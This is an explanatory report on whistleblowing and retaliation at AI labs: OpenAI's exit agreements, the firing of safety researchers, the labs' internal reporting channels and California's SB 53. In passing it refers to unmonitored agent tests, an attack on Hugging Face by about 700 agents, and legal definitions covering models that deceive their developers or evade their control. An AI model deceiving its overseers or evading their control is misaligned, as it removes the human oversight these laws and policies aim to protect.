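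He refused to sign. Vox, which broke the story that May, reported that the agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed. This made the practice hard to discover, because only someone willing to lose the money could describe it freely.

Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he had not known about the clause allowing this and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried Altman's signature, though he may not have read them closely. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares and released them from their non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

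On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. VentureBeat printed the full text, which has four demands:

- AI companies should not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money a worker has earned.
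- They should create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They should let staff raise these concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand is the most far-reaching, because a company that agreed to it would let each worker judge when the other processes had failed, and a mistaken worker could publish something dangerous or commercially valuable. The signatories argued that the companies' own channels could not be trusted to deal with the problem and that government oversight was too weak to replace them. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that rigorous debate was crucial. In the remarks quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, she did not address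 any of the four demands, though the company had by then set up an anonymous hotline.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. According to The Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements made staff give up any reward for reporting to the authorities and get the company's consent before giving federal officials information. SEC rules forbid companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations, and even an unenforced contract can break them. In 2023 the commission fined the hedge fund D. E. Shaw $10 million and the privately owned company Monolith Resources $225,000 over broadly similar agreements, so private ownership would not by itself have protected OpenAI. The company replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit terms. Senator Warren and Representative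 Trahan, both Democrats, also wrote to Altman that summer, citing the insiders' warnings.

The affair led to changes that have mostly helped people who have already left and want to give an opinion. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Jacob Coxon kept his OpenAI shares when he criticised the company in 2026, though a few years earlier OpenAI might have made him choose between the two. Staff who want to report a fact and keep their jobs have gained less, because confidentiality agreements remain and dismissal still wipes out unvested shares.

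### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after an internal investigation into leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relied on a report in The Information, said it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel two months later, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had formally warned him after he shared his memo about weak security with board members. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for anything sensitive. The company also objected that he had discussed policy with outsiders and had not been forthcoming with its investigators. Aschenbrenner said he was told that the security memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned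 again. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi adds that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling for the board to resign, and warns that all of this is one side of the story.

OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that Leopold Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure. Both sides agree that OpenAI accused him of leaking a document, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the alleged leak was the real reason he was fired. If OpenAI did tell him that his security memo was the deciding factor, that is the most direct evidence of retaliation in any of these cases, because employers seldom cite a complaint as a reason for firing someone. But the only public evidence for the remark is his own account.

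### The executive who opposed erotica

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false".

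Sayidali and colleagues report that she had also raised concerns about child safety and was dismissed within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with anything she had raised. The timing is suggestive but not strong evidence by itself, because safety executives object to things as part of their job, and almost any dismissal of one would come soon after an objection. The company's explanation is just as hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on a complaint involving another employee, whom OpenAI has a duty to protect from publicity, and the company has released no evidence.

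Her objection was about a consumer product, not the internal use of models, but outsiders face the same difficulty in both kinds of case. They can see that an employee objected and then lost her job, but not whether she lost it because she objected.

### The researchers who worked with METR

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped run the company's safety cases, its written arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

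The fullest account of what led up to this is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Over the summer, Balesni tried to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal along these lines, and Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible.

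OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff called in several employees that month and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted chat app. Some of the chats were set to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters and has since joined METR.

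OpenAI first said publicly that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. A week later, on 8 October, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the story and argue that it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

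The next day OpenAI released a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that the company had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also shared a memo, sent to staff before the letter became public, in which a research leader backed the letter's recommendations, so both sides claim to want the same things.

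| Matter | What both sides accept | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outside investigators | Korbak was the technical contact for METR | The misconduct went beyond work with outside evaluators | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and OpenAI gave its lack of trust over those talks as the reason |
| Signal | Some researchers used it with disappearing messages | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
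| Balesni's proposal | He discussed it with people inside and outside OpenAI | No specific public answer | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| An executive's email | Wang had access to the inbox | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Explanation | OpenAI has not published details | A pattern of misconduct and repeated breaches of clear policies | OpenAI put nothing in writing and never raised some of the allegations that colleagues were hearing |

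The motive for the firings is disputed. Korbak wrote in a post that he believed OpenAI had fired him for his months of warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), which reproduced the post. Balesni told his followers that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

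OpenAI's account has some merit. The company had tolerated a lot of public criticism from the three researchers. According to thezvi, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Employers also have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But OpenAI could have told the researchers privately what they had shared and with whom, and they say it never did. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a number of violations without naming one.

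Balesni has suggested a third possibility, that tired and suspicious people ran the investigation badly after a difficult summer. He said part of him hoped this was true, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It fits the public facts about as well as either official version. It would mean that nobody at OpenAI set out to punish safety work, though colleagues who saw the result would have much the same reason to be afraid.

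Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang accused the company of spreading vague rumours to discredit the three, according to KJZZ. The people reporting this fear have the most reason to do so, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they would still be frightening, because employees can't be sure of avoiding an offence if they don't know what it was. The letter asked for clear written rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help whichever side's account is true.

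The dismissals soon became a political issue. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that Texas congressman Greg Casar promised to demand an explanation. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that by 31 October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other advocates point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors.

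The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The access still falls well short of what Altman promised in September, as thezvi shows in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. One of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something. All three researchers regard the terms as a retreat, and Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the assessors what is going on.

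### Why retaliation is hard to prove

To win a retaliation case, a worker generally has to show that they made a report the law protects, that the employer knew about it, that the employer then punished them, and that the report was a reason for the punishment. There is usually a record of the first three. The fourth depends on what managers were thinking, and most of the evidence about that is in the company's own messages and personnel files.

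An employer accused of retaliation will nearly always give another reason for its actions, and an AI lab will rarely have trouble finding one. Its rules on information are broad, its researchers constantly discuss ideas with outsiders, and an investigator who reads someone's phone and inbox will probably find that they broke a rule. Even if the breach is real, it is hard to find out whether the company would have looked for it, or cared about it, if the worker had kept quiet.

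Lawyers look for indirect signs of retaliation, such as a dismissal soon after the report, a departure from normal procedure, or an explanation that keeps changing. The best evidence is often how the employer treated other people who did the same thing. If ten OpenAI researchers had used disappearing messages with outside colleagues and only the outspoken ones had lost their jobs, Korbak's point that the practice is common would strongly support a claim of retaliation. A court could order the company to hand over the records that would settle this, but a journalist can't.

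The rules on who must prove what can decide a retaliation case. Under a method that the US Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the worker first shows some grounds for suspicion. The employer must then state a legitimate reason for its action but need not prove it. The worker must then persuade the court that the stated reason is a pretext, without having been in the room when managers made the decision.

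Some whistleblower laws, including California's general whistleblower law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, shift part of the burden of proof to the employer. The worker must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), California's Supreme Court confirmed that workers suing under the state law do not have to disprove the employer's reason. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that whistleblowers under Sarbanes-Oxley do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

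Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that a researcher's complaint contributed to the dismissal, and a 55% chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway. If the researcher has to prove that the complaint made the difference, the researcher loses, because the chance of that is only 45%. Under a burden-shifting rule, the researcher only has to prove that the complaint contributed, and 60% is enough. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. A 55% chance falls well short of that standard, so the researcher wins on the same evidence.

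The shift does not help a worker whose report the law does not protect, and an employer can still meet the higher standard if it has good documentation of a serious offence by the worker. A case can also take years, and employment contracts often send disputes to private arbitration, where outsiders may never learn the result. But the shift makes it riskier for a company to say little about why it dismissed someone. In a case like that of the three researchers, OpenAI would have to produce evidence of what they shared and show that it had dismissed, or would have dismissed, someone less outspoken for sharing it, rather than just refer to a breach of trust.

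## Do the labs' own reporting channels work?

Staff at most of the leading labs can complain to a manager or an executive, or use a formal channel with some kind of written policy, a hotline and people who handle reports. Such a channel could have given the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring another place to raise their concerns after they received only a release date in reply.

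### What a sound channel needs

A frightened employee needs a reporting channel that keeps them anonymous but lets investigators write back, because investigators nearly always have questions. Even then, the details of a report can identify a member of a small team.

The investigator should not work for the person complained about. This is easiest if investigators answer to the board, and a complaint about a senior executive needs a route to board members anyway. Deadlines stop a company from quietly ignoring a complaint. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Without feedback, people who report a problem cannot tell whether the company has fixed it, rejected the complaint or lost it, so they cannot sensibly decide whether to take it further. If a company publishes how many reports it receives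 and what happens to them and to the people who made them, staff can judge the channel before they risk their jobs by using it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) turns these requirements into a 29-item checklist. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It took most of the items from the EU directive and two sets of international guidelines, and added some specific to AI, such as whether staff may report breaches of a safety framework.

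### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published its policy that October, after the scandal over its exit agreements. The three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed questions to the legal team and promised feedback only "on a case-by-case basis". OpenAI investigated alleged misconduct but sent concerns about business decisions, including research plans and launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions, so a complaint about a rushed test could have gone to the people who rushed it.

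OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is 13 pages long and much better. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, but mentions former employees only in an appendix for the EU. The compliance team now runs the Integrity Line, and "AI Safety Concerns" are a separate category. Examples in that category include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in launch processes and weaknesses in monitoring, so the policy clearly covers dangerous internal use.

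OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, compliance staff and subject-matter experts check whether the right decision makers had enough information. They can conclude that the decision was properly made, or take the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it.

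If the employees sent their emails about monitoring after 12 January, the policy already listed their complaint as a safety concern and required managers to escalate it promptly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the executives did so. Even if they had, the reviewers would have asked whether the right people had made the decision knowing the facts, and the executives knew the facts when they decided to keep going. So OpenAI could have fully followed its procedure and still left the tests unmonitored.

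OpenAI could handle a breach of its Preparedness Framework on either track, because it treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. The person reporting a breach will seldom know whether it was deliberate, so the compliance team will probably choose the track.

OpenAI promises that staff may report to any outside authority without telling the company first, and names Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general among others. The promise does not cover journalists, though the EU appendix acknowledges that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. The policy also lists media leaks, unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October faced accusations of this kind. According to Common Dreams, the company told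 staff that the researchers had shared information with an outside AI safety organisation. The policy therefore protects staff who report to a regulator, but may not protect those who go to an independent safety researcher.

In 2024 OpenAI forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the revised 2026 policy does not include this ban, though the company says it cannot see the data that would identify a reporter and will respect requests for anonymity.

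The nonprofit AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI its criticisms, though the company said a revision was already under way. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new policy wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations and called it the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. But AIWI still found no appeal process, no clear independence from the legal team and executives, and nothing to make the promises legally enforceable. A company can break a policy promise without breaking any law, unless a statute or contract also binds it.

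### What the other labs offer

Anthropic published its first whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff can report anonymously through an outside service and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer went to the company's president.

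This arrangement had a conflict of interest, because the officer approves decisions to develop and release models and may receive complaints about decisions he approved. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly fixes this. Staff can take complaints to another executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, update the board on reports every quarter and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It may announce a serious breach publicly but does not have to.

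Even with this narrow scope, staff can report some unsafe internal use, because the scaling policy includes commitments about it. Anthropic must assess some models that it uses only internally, and it must either follow the safeguards described in its risk reports or report any noteworthy departure from them. An engineer who found that monitoring described in a risk report was not running could therefore report a possible breach. An engineer who noticed a danger that no rule covered would have to rely on the unpublished policies. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its staff could report such dangers too.

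Google DeepMind has not published a policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists people to contact and bans retaliation. Other details come from Google's answers to the same survey, which outsiders cannot check against a document. Those answers describe the most generous protections of any lab. Google says its policy covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken, including scenarios where people lose control of a model, and protects former staff, contractors and academic partners. It also says it acknowledges reports within seven days, finishes handling them within 90, and protects disclosures outside the company when internal channels fail.

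Meta mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy in its code of conduct but does not publish the policy. It told FLI that it was writing another procedure, for AI, that would let staff report breaches of its safety framework and severe dangers to the public, anonymously if they wished. The reports would go to an internal governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Staff worried about pressure from the top of the AI division might hesitate to use the procedure.

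xAI offers least. In its 2025 answers, the only concerns its unpublished policy explicitly covered were violations of law. Reports went to a manager, human resources or the legal department, and no deadline applied. xAI did protect reports to regulators.

| Company | Published | Breaches of the safety framework | Dangers that break no rule | Who receives or handles reports | Promise about going outside |
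|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole policy | Yes | Yes, by informal review | Compliance team, with subject experts | Any authority, at any time |
| Anthropic | Policy on scaling-policy breaches only | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or a board member | Broad, by its own account |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account | Board committee, compliance, legal and HR | Broad, by its own account |
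| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Planned | Planned, for severe dangers | Planned: governance body and two AI executives | Not public in full |
| xAI | Nothing | No | No | Manager, legal or HR | Regulators |

### Scoring the policies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) rated each company from 0 to 10 on each item, using public documents and the survey, and gave zero where it had no information. The overall score is the average of five category scores. In each table cell, the first number is from FLI's November 2025 scores and the second is from its July 2026 update, which used evidence up to 3 June.

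| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 7, 8 | 8, 8 | 7, 6 | 7, 7 | 3, 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 6, 8 | 2, 6 | 1, 1 |
| Investigation | 1, 3 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Oversight of the system itself | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 9, 10 | 7, 6 | 9, 9 | 0, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Overall | 4.7, 5.7 | 4.8, 5.4 | 4.9, 5.6 | 2.2, 4.7 | 1.0, 1.0 |

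The ranking of the top three means very little. In July, FLI gave OpenAI zero for letting investigators and anonymous reporters talk to each other, though OpenAI promises this and had scored ten for it in November. Correcting that score would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6. But FLI also gave OpenAI full marks for two deadlines that OpenAI promises only for reports of misconduct. For someone reporting a safety concern, both scores should arguably be zero, which would bring OpenAI down to about 4.8.

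The scores also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Meta's mark for AI-specific provisions rose from 0 to 8 after it answered the survey, even though its AI procedure was still unfinished. Anthropic's mark for protecting responsible disclosures to the media fell from 10 to 0 after it published its policy, most likely because FLI had relied on Anthropic's survey answer until it could read the policy itself. If so, a company that publishes an honest policy can score lower than one that publishes nothing and describes itself favorably.

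The pattern across the categories is more reliable. All the leading labs score fairly well on ways to submit a report and much worse on what happens afterwards. All five scored zero both for having their system independently audited and for measuring how well it works. These zeros may partly reflect secrecy, since a lab could be measuring its system without telling anyone.

FLI's seven outside reviewers also looked at how companies had treated staff, and thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They criticized Meta most, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book criticizing the company. On stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation got close to Facebook.

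### The campaign to publish

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 organisations and experts have signed up, including Transparency International, the National Whistleblower Center and FLI. The two main bodies that rate the labs, AIWI and FLI, are therefore allies.

AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company says it has a whistleblowing policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs. OpenAI was the first to reach Level 1, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. At that point, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were still at Level 0, and no company had reached Level 2. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing evidence that its system performs badly.

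AIWI's best argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that they contain no trade secrets. Large companies in other industries, such as Heineken and ABN Amro, publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% also published figures on their whistleblowing cases.

One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that his group had offered the company help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he still hoped to work with it. The letter is not public, so it is unclear whether the company had a fair complaint, perhaps about how AIWI had contacted its employees. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

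### Pressure valve or company shield

Transformer says a good channel could be a "pressure valve" that lets a company deal with problems early, before employees take their fears and documents elsewhere. The monitoring emails, which leaked only after executives had answered them, are consistent with this. A company also knows things that an outsider would take weeks to learn. OpenAI argues, reasonably, that safety concerns need a lot of context and are often best discussed during ordinary work, but this is less helpful when the people in the discussion want to launch.

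Many lawyers who represent whistleblowers are more skeptical of internal channels. The National Whistleblower Center, as quoted by AIWI, generally advises people to avoid them, especially those run by company lawyers, who "are required to act in the best interest of the company". Company lawyers need not pass a complaint to the government. They may also be able to claim that their discussions of it are confidential, which would keep some of the best evidence of retaliation out of court. OpenAI's transfer of reports from its legal team to its compliance team reduces this problem, but its lawyers can still take part in investigations, as can its security staff, who ran the inquiry into the three dismissed researchers.

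AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers report internally first and would make up most of the victims even if the risk were equal. If 75 of 100 whistleblowers start internally, the share among the commission's award winners, and 20 of the 100 suffer retaliation, then 95% of those 20, or 19, are internal reporters. That is 25% of the 75 who started internally, compared with 4% of the other 25, which would make internal reporting about six times as risky. Award winners may differ from other whistleblowers, so the true ratio could be quite different. The gap could also exist simply because employers can't punish whistleblowers they don't know about.

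AIWI campaigns for better internal channels, but it also tells insiders to see an independent lawyer before using one for anything serious. Both positions are probably right. Going outside first may be safer for the worker, but when a test is running without monitoring, only people inside the company can stop it that afternoon. A complaint to a state official could take months.

A reporting channel only works if staff are willing to use it. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt poorly informed about their company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took whistleblowing training. AIWI chose these remarks to support its campaign, so they show that some staff have these fears but not how many.

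### The numbers nobody has published

The labs could largely settle whether their channels work by publishing data. The number of reports is hard to interpret alone, because a lab with three reports a year may be well run or may have staff who are afraid to report. The share of anonymous reports would help, since a fall over several years suggests growing trust. The labs could also publish how many reports they upheld, how long each took and what they changed as a result.

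To measure retaliation, a lab could count how many employees who reported concerns left within a year, and compare them with similar colleagues who reported nothing. If 12 of 40 reporters left, against 4 of 40 colleagues, that would be alarming, though unhappy people may be more likely both to report and to leave. Counting only complaints of retaliation would miss people who left without complaining. FLI suggests an anonymous survey asking all staff whether they can raise safety concerns without fear, and treats agreement by at least 70% of staff as good practice.

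The most useful test of the reporting channels would start from the accidents. OpenAI is already reviewing its agents' past tests. For each incident it finds, it could check whether anyone had warned of the weakness beforehand, through which channel, and what the company did about it. If most of the warnings had led to a fix, the pressure-valve view would look much stronger. The review would also need to count warnings that prevented accidents.

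California now requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Publishing the number of complaints would not expose trade secrets. Anthropic has informally given METR some information on how much staff use its channel, and its scaling policy requires quarterly updates to the board on reports of noncompliance, so it could publish a summary with little extra work.

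## What does California's SB 53 protect?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law of its kind. One part, in California's Business and Professions Code, requires AI companies to publish safety rules, follow them and report certain accidents. Another, in the Labor Code, bars the companies from punishing employees who report certain dangers or breaches. The company duties matter to whistleblowers as much as the ban on retaliation, because an employee can report a failure to meet almost any of them as a breach of law.

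The Act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify. In late January 2026, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was known to count as large. Anthropic had already told legislators that the bill would apply to developers like itself.

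### The duties that reach internal use

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must address, and several concern models nobody outside the company can see. The company must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade its oversight.

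The Act sets no minimum standard for any of this. Before the final votes, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company that promises to monitor every test breaks the law if it leaves one unmonitored, but probably wouldn't if it had only promised to consider monitoring. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. However, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so it can't weaken a promise quietly.

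A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The Act requires a public risk report only when a company deploys a model, which the Act defines as making it available to a third party, not counting outside testers. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would never have needed a public report, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

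Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but it only has to review reports from companies.

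Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. LawAI considers this one of the Act's main gains because employees are now protected when they tell the authorities that a company's public account of its safety work is untrue.

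Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. The penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing that fine, though an employee could still report the breach.

### The two definitions

Much of the Act depends on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of one very large harm, either death or serious injury for more than 50 people or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The risk must be that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a model, will contribute materially to that harm. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

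- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The word "use" extends the Act to models that never leave the company. The Act excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property.

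A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or altering or copying them without authority, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

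*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, shows that the Labor Code uses slightly wider versions of both terms. They apply to any general-purpose model from a frontier developer, however little computing power went into it, and stolen weights count even if the theft causes only property loss. The wider versions don't add to what a company must report, but they help determine which employees have the stronger protection, because the Act identifies those employees by their responsibility for critical safety incidents.

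### What the thresholds leave out

The harm threshold is high. A danger to exactly 50 people falls short, and LawAI knows of no precedent for such a number in whistleblower law. The Act requires a risk to be "material" but gives no figure for probability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people. The 1,000 deaths exceed the threshold, and the Act does not use the expected number of deaths, which is 20. But nobody knows whether a court would call a 2% chance "material", so the tester has to guess when deciding whether to report.

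The "single incident" wording excludes harm that builds up across separate incidents. If agents stole $30 million from each of 40 companies in unconnected thefts over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times. A coordinated campaign might count as one incident, and the attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face presumably would, but the Act does not define the term.

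The law does not cover other harms, however large. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid, the clause on attacks without human oversight would not apply, because the criminal would be directing the cyberattack. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, gives the example of an employee who learns that a model fosters emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. That could harm many people but would probably not be covered.

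The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception is sensible because labs learn a great deal by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a duty to report every success would discourage them from trying. But it also means the state may not learn of a worrying result until the same behaviour appears somewhere else. The exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it would not obviously apply if a model deceived its developer during a test of its hacking skills.

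The definitions also set a lower threshold for the accidents a company must report than for the risks an employee can report. A loss of control that kills one person is a critical safety incident, which the company must report. An employee who expects such an incident cannot report it as a catastrophic risk, because one death is far below the threshold, and needs to find a breach of law to report instead.

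### Who may report what

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who reports a breach of law, including, since January, any violation of SB 53. SB 53 also added protection for reporting a danger where no law has been broken, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

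| | Report of a breach of law | Report of a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| Subject | Any breach of law, including a lab's failure to follow its own published framework | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
| Protected recipients | A government or law enforcement agency, a boss, a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry | The attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
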